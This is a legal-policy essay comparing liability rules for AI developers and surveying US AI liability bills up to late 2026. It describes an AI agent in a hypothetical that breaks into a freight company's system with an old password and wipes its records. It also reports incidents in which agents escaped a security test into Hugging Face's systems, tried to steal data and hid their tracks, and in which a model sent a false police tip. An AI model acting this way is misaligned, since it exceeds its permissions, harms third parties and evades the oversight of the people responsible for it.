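In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) also favours negligence, because it focuses on the people who design and test AI systems. But he doubts that juries can easily say what a reasonable developer does. Experts have argued for decades about how to write software, with little evidence that any one method is clearly safer. He therefore suggests that courts might judge AI developers by professional custom, as they judge doctors.

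The difference matters when experts disagree. Suppose some developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while others rely on a second system to screen the model's answers. A jury applying ordinary negligence could find either method unreasonable, but under a professional standard, a developer that had properly followed either one would have met its duty, provided each had a respectable following. Choi thinks this would let developers experiment while holding them liable for practices that no expert would defend. He suggests that experts compile a list of the worst practices, as they have begun to do in cybersecurity.

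Like Musser's proposal, a professional standard would help customers with financial losses. But Musser would limit claims mainly to customers, while Choi starts from the general duty not to endanger others.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the profession. Choi says a court might expect someone who builds models to know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans training data to know as much as a school or college graduate. Hobbyists build models too. Companies could also give more work to contractors and then deny responsibility for it. And engineers may not make some of the most important decisions. A standard for engineers would not obviously cover a chief executive who chooses a launch date, yet the Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cut months of planned safety testing to a week.

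Choi sees some reason to expect AI developers to agree on good practice, because there are few of them at the commercial frontier and they use similar methods. If they do agree, ordinary negligence will work well enough and the professional standard will be less necessary. The professional standard is most useful while experts disagree, but that is also when courts will find it hardest to identify the experts.

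### AI as a product

Catherine Sharkey is probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, according to Ramakrishnan. In a 2024 article on AI in medical devices, she argues that a victim could base a product claim on many of a developer's choices, including how it cleaned the training data and tested the model. The European Union has chosen a similar approach, and Judge Conway allowed product liability in *Garcia*. Product liability lets a bystander sue and covers every company in the chain of sale, so a victim can recover from a deployer if the developer is bankrupt or abroad.

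Product liability applies only to things a business sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover a stolen model or one that a developer uses only internally, and probably not one that the developer gives away without a commercial motive. It would therefore not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

He also thinks that the rule can distract a jury. California's standard instructions tell jurors to consider the cost of "an alternative design". That makes sense if a developer told its chatbot to please users above all else. But nobody chooses the billions of numbers inside a model one by one, because training sets them by trial and error. The real mistake may be that the developer tested too little, or that its staff overlooked an alert about a dangerous user, and neither of these is a design in the ordinary sense.

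His last objection is that product law was made for consumers. A federal appeals court rejected the claim over fertiliser used in a bomb, reasoning that the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect, although the victims were not farmers. Similarly, a model that helps with cyberattacks may do exactly what its user expects.

Sharkey's approach partly answers the second objection, because jurors can hear about testing when they assess a design. In many states, a victim can bring a negligence claim alongside the product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts both points and says he is open to adding product liability to negligence, but he fears that a confusing instruction on one claim will affect how jurors decide the other. In a forthcoming paper that Ramakrishnan cites, Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham argue for negligence in some cases and for product liability, strict liability or no liability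 in others. The remaining dispute is mostly about what share of AI cases product law should govern.

### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema, Weil compares the most advanced AI with two activities that already carry strict liability, blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. His strongest argument is that customers can put pressure on the developer of a risky system by switching to a competitor, but strangers who have never used it can't. If the developer must pay whenever its system injures a stranger, it has a reason to look for any precaution worth its cost, including ones that no court or regulator has thought of.

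Weil also thinks strict liability suits AI because experts disagree so much about how dangerous it is. A regulator has to decide that in advance, but a court can wait and charge for the harm that occurs. A developer that believes its system is safe should expect to pay very little. The weakness is that an overconfident developer will take too few precautions, and people will be harmed before it learns of its mistake.

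Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which Herbosch also raised, is that developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model's ability to find security flaws in code saves programmers and their customers $5 million a year but earns the developer only $500,000. A few criminals use it to cause $1 million a year in damage that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Society gains $4 million overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $500,000 a year and would be better off disabling the feature. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and keep the feature running.

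Weil answers that governments should reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision. Even with a $10 million grant, the developer would be $500,000 richer if it disabled the feature. The government would have to subsidise that specific feature, and thousands of others, which would take more knowledge than it is likely to have. This is a strong objection to strict liability for every misuse of a model. It is weaker if the rule covers only exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, but then courts would have to decide which abilities qualify.

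### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule gives a developer enough reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, but Ramakrishnan thinks negligence copes better. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in harm, and gives the cost and effect of three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
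|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public. Under strict liability, though, the developer would choose the basic one, because its cost and the expected loss total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

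In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if the court demands less care than it should. If the court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, saving $10 million compared with the basic programme. But Learned Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, because its last $150 million would prevent an expected $800 million of harm. If the court applied the formula correctly, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would still prefer the basic programme at $60 million.

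Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. The podcast AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes his plan to let people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of his Harvard talk, lists the plan's parts as strict liability for developers, insurance requirements that increase as their models gain dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

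Suppose that each release of a certain kind of model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is

$10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million per release

Suppose also that 1% of these releases cause a smaller accident of a similar kind, which the developer can afford to compensate. To collect an average of $100 million per release, courts would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to each smaller accident:

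$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

About 1,000 of these accidents would occur over 100,000 releases. Liability for them would total $10 trillion, the cost of the one catastrophe expected over that many releases. A developer facing this rule would have a reason to spend up to $100 million per release to remove the danger.

The award depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. The table shows how it changes if either is ten times higher or lower:

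| Chance of catastrophe | 0.1% of releases cause a smaller accident | 1% do | 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

A jury's award could vary by a factor of 10,000 depending on which side's experts it believed. Ordinary strict liability avoids this problem because it applies only after actual harm, which Weil counts among its advantages. But his punitive damages would still require a forecast, although the court would have evidence from one accident when making it.

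A developer might also prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. If a filter halved the number of accidents, expected punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $50 million per release, although the risk of catastrophe they were supposed to reflect had not changed. The court would have to notice this and double the award.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for outrageous or reckless conduct, but Weil's version would apply to careful developers too. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A $10 billion award for a $5 million accident would be 2,000 times the compensation.

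Strict liability doesn't have to include these damages, however. The model bill summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable when they cause a catastrophe.

### The AI as employee or contractor

An employer must pay when an employee carelessly injures somebody while working, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Several scholars would apply this rule, called vicarious liability, to the users and developers of AI systems. A court would ask whether the AI's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it.

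Ramakrishnan identifies problems with holding developers liable when their AI is careless. Suppose a chatbot says that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made up the answer, a court could find the chatbot careless and hold the developer liable. But if it copied the answer from a faulty database that the developer supplied, the chatbot may have acted reasonably, and the developer would escape this kind of liability despite having chosen the database. The rule is also hard to apply to downloaded models, which no longer act on the developer's behalf.

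Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, develops the comparison for agents by examining how a person and an agent worked together. One example comes from a New York Times report. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs to sponsor the event. Yao would have a court read the agent's log and ask four questions about the step that did the damage:

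1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent do something risky, such as spend a lot of money or affect an outsider, without asking first?

If the agent used an unauthorised method to reach the user's goal, as in Davos, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. People generally aren't liable for their contractors' methods, so the user would usually not be liable. If the agent abandoned the user's goal for one of its own, the developer would face strict product liability.

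The contractor comparison explains why the user should not pay, but a human contractor would then pay instead, and an agent can't. Yao makes the developer liable for failing to build in a safeguard, such as a spending limit or a request for confirmation. That is close to an ordinary design claim. The proposal's use of logs is more original, because they would let a court decide who was responsible for each step without understanding how the model works. Developers usually control those logs, so Yao would let courts infer that any missing logs would have counted against the developer. Yao admits that users may learn to click "approve" without reading.

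### Contracts or delay

Ball proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use and that developers gain protection from tort claims. His plan depends on his view of lawsuits as a casino, where a few victims win enormous awards and many win nothing. Some states also cap damages. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that a contract could promise compensation in advance, and sometimes more than a lawsuit would provide. Cloud computing companies already promise to cover some customers' losses from low-risk uses. Customers would need to know how reliable each model is before agreeing on a price, so Ball would require developers to publish basic facts about training, security and test results.

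Strangers remain the hardest case for this plan. Legislators who set minimum terms to protect strangers would have to decide what a stranger receives and when. That is the same choice between negligence and strict liability that the contracts were supposed to avoid.

Kevin Frazier, a lawyer at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely heavily on either tort law or new state statutes. He argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges and state officials lack the necessary expertise, and that the technology and public expectations are still changing. Small developers, unlike large ones, can't afford lawyers to follow dozens of state laws. He wants Congress to prevent the states from creating 50 different systems. He still calls the lawsuit against Character.AI "unquestionably warranted".

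Weil replies that Congress has a poor record of regulating technology, so blocking state law would probably leave nothing in its place. He adds that the basic principles of negligence are much the same everywhere, and that strict liability creates no separate compliance rules for a company to learn. He is right that one duty to pay for harm is simpler than many sets of required procedures, but he overstates how uniform tort law is. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that states have disagreed sharply about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, and expect similar disagreements over the misuse of AI.

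The American Law Institute might reduce those differences. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The institute's website, The ALI Adviser, has published the abstract of Ramakrishnan's article under the same subject. Such projects usually take several years, and their influence varies. Judges widely followed section 402A, but the warranty against known software defects that the institute proposed in 2009 had little effect.

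### One break-in under every rule

Suppose a retailer's website fails and an employee tells an AI agent to fix the server. The agent traces the fault to a connection with a freight company. It finds an old password in a file, logs in to the freight company's system without permission and changes some settings. This fixes the website but wipes the freight company's delivery records. Restoring them costs $60,000, and the freight company loses $240,000 in business. The freight company has no contract with the agent's developer.

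| Rule | What the freight company would have to show | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A reasonable precaution would have prevented the break-in | Developer, retailer or both, if the records count as property |
| Ramakrishnan's negligence | The agent did something that would be a crime for a person | Developer, unless the jury believes it was careful |
| Professional negligence | The developer departed from every accepted practice | Developer |
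| Product liability | The agent is a product and a safer design was available | Developer, if the records count as property |
| Weil's strict liability | The agent wrongfully caused the loss | Developer |
| Vicarious liability | An employee who did the same would have committed a tort at work | Retailer, developer or both |
| Yao's framework | The log shows a risky step that nobody approved | Developer |
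| Ball's contracts | The developer's contract with the retailer covers outsiders | Whoever the contract names |
| Frazier's delay | The same as for ordinary negligence, unless Congress blocks the claim | The same as for ordinary negligence |

Under ordinary negligence, the freight company could argue that the developer should have limited the agent to computers the retailer had approved. That precaution is cheap and would have stopped the break-in. The economic loss rule is a larger problem, because if a court treats the records as mere information, the company may recover none of its $300,000, however careless the developer was. Ramakrishnan's wider duty deals with this directly, because breaking into a computer is a crime. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but it would help with this problem only if the new rule also covered financial loss.

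The freight company had left an old password in use, which could also reduce what it recovers. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the developer, 10% on the retailer and 20% on the freight company, the freight company could recover at most $240,000.

The result changes if the agent asks the employee for permission to log in to the freight company's system and the employee clicks "approve". Yao's framework then shifts much of the responsibility to the retailer. So does a narrower form of strict liability that Weil helped draft for a Rhode Island bill, which holds the developer liable only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen the wrong. A jury in an ordinary negligence case could still blame the developer if the request was misleading, or if the agent had already made the employee approve 200 harmless requests that morning.

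If the developer is instead still testing the agent in its own offices, with no retailer involved, product liability does not apply because the developer has not sold anything. There is also no customer contract that could compensate outsiders. The freight company would have to rely on negligence or on a form of strict liability that covers a developer's own use of its models.

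## AI liability bills since 2023, measured against the software reforms

American legislators have turned several of the scholars' rules into bills. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, though California and Colorado had made narrower changes to state law.

Five proposals would make AI developers easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft with similar liability rules in March 2026, and the Future of Life Institute published its model bill on catastrophes in July. Two proposals about AI agents followed that autumn, one from Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy and the other from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan.

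| Proposal | Who could sue | For what loss | Under what standard | Main defendant | Could a contract waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals and attorneys general | Injury, property damage, financial loss, distress, damage to reputation | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defects | Developer | No |
| Blackburn's draft | People harmed by an AI system | Much the same | Much the same | Developer | No |
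| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Victims and attorneys general | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability | Developer of a frontier model | No |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Victims and attorneys general | Damage and loss from hacking | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowledge for operators | Developer or operator | Outsiders have no contract |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act draft | Outsiders | Harm caused by AI agents | Liability even with reasonable care | Developer | Outsiders have no contract |

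### The AI LEAD Act

Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act as introduced, a victim could win if the developer was careless in designing the system, was careless in warning about it, or broke an express promise. A victim could also win if the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if the developer had taken all possible care. This last rule repeats the language of section 402A almost word for word.

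The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines an AI system broadly enough to include any software that can make or assist a prediction, recommendation, action or decision by computational methods, "whether dynamic or static". Timberline's bidding program would qualify because it searched for the cheapest combination of subcontractors, and so would many spreadsheets. If courts applied the definition as written, the Act would be a general software liability law, and it would settle whether software is a product, which American courts have disputed since the 1980s.

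That broad definition of a developer would also cover volunteers, because it includes anyone who designs or codes a system for someone else to use and makes no exception for unpaid work. The Biden administration's strategy and the European directive both protected volunteers, and Congress could easily copy either approach.

The Act's largest change is that it counts financial injury as harm, so the economic loss rule would no longer stop an individual who could prove carelessness or a defect from recovering a purely financial loss. A customer paying $20 a month whose AI agent sent $5,000 to the wrong account could seek the full $5,000, instead of the $240 or less that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms allow.

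The bill gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, although Section 101 is headed "Developer liability for harm to business or consumer" and the findings mention small businesses. On a plain reading, a business such as Delta could not have used it to sue CrowdStrike. The argument about bargaining in *East River* is a respectable reason to leave companies out, but the heading suggests that the omission is a drafting mistake.

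A business could still benefit from the Act's ban on waivers, which would stop developers from using contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability under the Act or related state law. Mortenson might therefore have kept its ordinary contract claim for $1.95 million, because a court could well have found it unreasonable to cap that claim at the price of eight copies of the software. The ban would fix the weakness Kaner complained of in the 1990s, but it goes further than he wanted because it would forbid any waiver of rights between a developer and a deployer, even if both were large companies.

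#### Proving the defect

A victim claiming careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design at issue was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A jury could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects usually cause, provided that other causes were not solely responsible. Jean Bookout's lawyers relied on the same inference when they could not show which bit had flipped in her Toyota. Much of the bill is less radical than it looks, since Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators.

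The bill requires proof of an alternative design for careless design claims but not for strict liability claims, and it does not define "defective". A victim's lawyer could therefore avoid the requirement by describing the same flaw as a dangerous defect. Judges would then have to decide what makes a design defective, a question that section 402A left open in the 1960s and the American Law Institute tried to answer in 1998. Congress could avoid repeating that dispute by choosing a test now.

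#### Letting the deployer go

A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was present and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Carelessness alone would not prevent dismissal. This reverses the pattern in the software cases, where juries put most of the fault on whoever was operating the machine.

Putting the cost on the developer makes sense for a bug that only the developer can find, but less sense for a case like Horizon. The Post Office used the system for its intended purpose, and Fujitsu could afford to pay, so under the bill an American equivalent of the Post Office could leave the federal case while the company that wrote the code stayed. Victims could still sue a careless deployer under state law, but the bill would weaken the pressure on deployers to choose safer products. Galasso and Luo found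 that hospitals buy safer devices when they fear being sued.

If the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. A small clinic that used a free model from a foreign laboratory might therefore pay for the laboratory's mistakes. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

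When both are at fault, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused, which combines two opposite rules. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, with 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on a clinic that has gone bankrupt. The developer would owe the full $1 million under joint and several liability, but $700,000 if it were liable only for its portion.

The Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over an older injury. That would help victims who are still within the four-year time limit. But covering older injuries can't make anyone more careful about harm that has already happened, and developers would object that they had set their prices under different rules.

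The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* says the bill encourages safety without telling companies which steps to take. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors included a finding that the bill creates product liability rules without affecting expressive speech. Congress can't settle a constitutional question by adding a finding, so a company such as Character Technologies could raise its First Amendment defence again.

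Blackburn's draft, which she called the Trump America AI Act, runs to nearly 300 pages and includes much the same liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) lists its other provisions, including a duty of care for chatbots and fines of at least $1 million a day for developers of advanced AI who avoid mandatory federal evaluations. The draft would also repeal section 230 after two years. Repeal might change little for chatbots, which section 230 may not protect anyway, but social networks would lose a great deal of legal protection.

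### When agents break in

The bills of autumn 2026 responded to a kind of incident that earlier drafters had not had in mind. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its security evaluations had spread into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) describes it as an example of agents leaving their intended environment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the Senate's response, reports that about 1,200 agents broke out of the test and tried to steal data and hide their tracks. Forkast puts the number of unauthorised actions at about 17,600.

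More cases followed. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley listed attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and company and university websites. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

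The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, fits these cases badly. A person who knowingly breaks into another company's computers commits a crime, but Alston & Bird (2026) point out that an agent may be pursuing its assigned task by a method nobody authorised. Another witness at the hearing described an easier case, in which there is a human intruder to prosecute. An AI model guided the intruder into a water plant's control network and tried more than 2,800 logins.

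Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests a way to use the existing law against a developer. One provision covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to tell a very capable model to exploit vulnerabilities with its safeguards switched off and some access to the internet. That is a reasonable description of carelessness, but the provision also requires the entry itself to be intentional. If nobody at the company meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, the argument may fail.

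The hacking law is another barrier for victims. It is the only federal statute that might have let Hugging Face recover its financial losses, but since 2001 it has expressly barred private lawsuits for the negligent design of software.

#### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend that law. According to 葉's summary, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims, and state attorneys general could also bring cases.

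In the Hugging Face break-in, the knowledge requirement would be easy to satisfy because OpenAI was running a security test. The case would depend on whether OpenAI had isolated the agents well enough, which requires weighing cost against risk, as in *Carroll Towing*. The AI LEAD Act would help Hugging Face much less. It gives companies no right to sue, and its design rules apply to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, but these agents were still in testing.

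The bill would also avoid the economic loss rule. Under the hacking law, "loss" already includes the cost of restoring data and the revenue a victim loses while its service is interrupted. The freight company in the earlier example, whose records an agent wiped, would therefore not have to persuade a court that files are property. It could claim the $60,000 it spent on restoring the records, and probably the part of its $240,000 in lost business that came from the interruption.

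Because the Hawley-Murphy bill includes the words "should have known," a developer that never tested its agents for hacking ability could still be liable. The American Law Institute's 2009 warranty and the Solarium Commission's draft covered only known flaws, so not testing could help a developer avoid liability.

The bill repeats the Solarium draft's mistake of covering break-ins but not errors in general. Suppose one agent enters a supplier's server without permission and wipes 10,000 records, while another wipes the same number from its own user's server by mistake. The loss is the same, and the developers may have been equally careless, but only the first victim would have a claim under the bill. The proposals about vulnerabilities had the same problem, as CrowdStrike's update showed.

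Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. American criminal law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness that severely, and a jury would have to find the carelessness proven beyond reasonable doubt. Security companies also deliberately build agents that can hack, to test their customers' defences. These companies' liability would depend on how courts interpreted the word "reasonable". It would be wiser to keep the negligence standard for compensation and reserve criminal charges for recklessness.

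Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that consumer protection law and state tort law could already support civil claims, but he also encouraged them to adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about competing with China. Hawley had announced the bill the day before the hearing. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the two senators had introduced it.

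#### The CLAIM Act and the kill switch

Trahan's draft, released on 7 October, is closer to what Ohm wanted. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Weil told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do something criminal for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

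This addresses the people software law served worst, those who had no contract with the developer, such as passengers stranded by the CrowdStrike outage. Strict liability would also spare them the cost of hiring engineers to show what a careful developer would have done. Ramakrishnan's objection that developers might disable useful features is weaker for agents that break into other people's computers than for models that give useful information to criminals, because few customers need an agent to break in without permission.

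Two other bills might help victims indirectly. The AI Kill Switch Act would make large developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced systems. It would also make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including the model itself, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Bookout's lawyers had no trace of the fault they were suing over, so a duty to preserve evidence could matter as much as a new right to sue. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the government's standards institute to publish guidelines for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a developer had not followed them, a victim could point that out to a jury.

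### Bills about catastrophes

California's SB 1047 was the first of these bills to come close to becoming law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling disasters, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

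SB 1047 offered victims little that was new, because negligence law already requires reasonable care and only the state attorney general could have sued under the bill. It would mainly have added public enforcement, including against imminent threats, which is useful for disasters too large for any developer to pay for.

The model bill from the Future of Life Institute uses the same measure of computing power but replaces reasonable care with strict liability. It would apply when a model caused at least one of four results, in a single event or over any 12 months:

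- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- $1 billion in property damage

All the frontier developers behind a model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full damages from the richest one. Deployers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt. The developer could not use contracts to make them reimburse it, and could not insist on private arbitration. A company that released a model for anyone to download would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered copies. The proposal is model legislation, so it has no force unless a legislature adopts it.

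These terms remove several of the obstacles that protected software developers, but only in a small class of cases. An attack like NotPetya, if a frontier model caused it, would probably qualify because of the damage to infrastructure. But if a similar attack hit only ordinary businesses, lawyers would argue about whether an unusable computer counts as property damage.

Under the 12-month rule, a chatbot linked to 100 suicides in a year might meet the threshold even though each death happened separately. The family of any one victim would have to prove that the chatbot caused the 99 other deaths before strict liability applied to its own case. Coordinated lawsuits like those against OpenAI could make that possible, but a family suing alone could not afford it.

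Strict liability also cannot make a developer pay more money than it has. The institute's summary contains no insurance requirement, though Weil's plan for catastrophic risks includes one. The Solarium Commission worried instead that developers could owe too much, so it capped their liability. A bill about catastrophes needs to require enough insurance to pay victims and state what happens once that insurance runs out.

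Contrary to what the institute wants, a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it.

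Suppose a careless developer's model kills 99 people, and each family can prove a loss of $5 million. Ordinary negligence law would make the developer pay $495 million. If the model killed one more person, the Illinois bill could reduce what the developer owes to nothing, while the Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer pay $500 million without proof of carelessness. A rule that takes away victims' claims because there are too many victims is hard to defend, even though there are arguments for capping what a company owes after a disaster.

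### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The bill covers AI that professionals use to serve clients, such as a system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), as the bill is numbered, would make the developer immune from civil liability for the system's errors if it published a technical account of the system's training, testing and limits and told professionals clearly where the system fails. The developer would also have to publish the instructions that govern the system's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

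The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. A developer could also lose it by failing to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, if the delay caused the harm.

Such disclosure might have kept Mortenson from submitting its low bid, and the American Law Institute based its 2009 warranty on the same idea. But under that warranty, disclosing a defect protected the seller only from liability for hiding it, and other claims could survive. Disclosure under the RISE Act would usually end the claim.

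This matters most when a flaw is cheap to fix. Negligence law gives a developer a reason to spend $50,000 on a repair that would prevent an expected $100,000 in injuries. Under the RISE Act, the developer might instead spend $1,000 describing the flaw and leave it unfixed. A patient's lawyer could argue that skipping such a cheap repair was reckless, but recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence.

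If a doctor ignores a clear warning, supporters can answer that the professional is there to catch the mistake and is usually insured. But if the doctor uses the system exactly as a careful doctor would and it still gives a convincing wrong answer, the doctor has done nothing wrong, the developer is immune, and the patient bears the whole loss. The patient also never saw the documents that earned the developer its immunity. Because the 30 days run from when the developer discovers a failure, a developer would also benefit from not looking for failures.

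An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection against claims for injury and property damage. This would have addressed the complaint that nobody knows what reasonable care requires, as the Biden administration's safe harbour was meant to do for secure software. The private bodies could also update their standards faster than a legislature could.

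The weakness of certification is that developers would choose and pay their certifier. If one certifier requires $10 million of testing and another $1 million, the second will attract more customers unless the state withdraws its approval. A court could also learn little from a general certificate about the particular mistake that hurt someone, which was Lipner's objection to fixed lists of software flaws. It would be safer to treat certification as evidence of care that a victim can rebut. The AI LEAD Act would treat compliance with safety regulations similarly, as evidence in the developer's favour that doesn't end the case, though breaking a regulation would make a system defective.

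The Y2K Act of 1999 limited lawsuits before the harm occurred, but it is an awkward precedent for these bills because it concerned a single known fault with a fixed date. A developer of medical AI doesn't know which faults it will have to fix, and the RISE Act's immunity would have no end date.

### What the states have changed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm from AI. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were at fault.

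The law bars the argument that failed for Air Canada. It probably changes few results, because American judges seemed unlikely to accept that argument anyway, but it saves victims the cost of answering it. The law does not stop jurors from shifting the AI's share of the blame to the victim, as some volunteers did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. A judge could reduce that risk by telling jurors that an AI's mistake counts as part of the case against whoever built or used the AI.

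In 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with one on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The new law divides fault between developers and deployers. For example, if a lender's program unlawfully rejects an applicant, and the developer trained the program on biased data while the lender ignored complaints, a court might assign 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the lender.

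This follows the Cali verdict more closely than the AI LEAD Act does, because it keeps a careless deployer in the case. It also gives both companies a reason to prevent the mistake. But if each defendant owes only its own share and the developer has no money, the applicant would collect $30,000, a risk the plaintiffs in *Benavides* also faced.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to go further than either state. His proposal would apply the criminal law on aiding and abetting to developers and deployers of autonomous systems, according to Nair's *Three Bills, Three Theories*. Companies would also face criminal and civil liability if they failed to deal with known loopholes, Forkast reports. Aiding a crime normally requires intent to help the person committing it, and a developer with millions of users will rarely have that intent towards any one of them. The rule about known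 loopholes would be easier to use, but it has the same weakness as every other rule that depends on knowledge.

### Preemption and the next Congress

Congress could override all of these state laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard for AI. The Fulcrum reports that the proposal would let states enforce their own laws protecting children, consumers and public safety. But developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools, and the White House wanted Congress to avoid open-ended liability. An exemption for every kind of misuse would be broader than anything software developers won in the courts. In *Benavides*, for instance, the driver misused Autopilot and Tesla still had to pay for a third of the harm.

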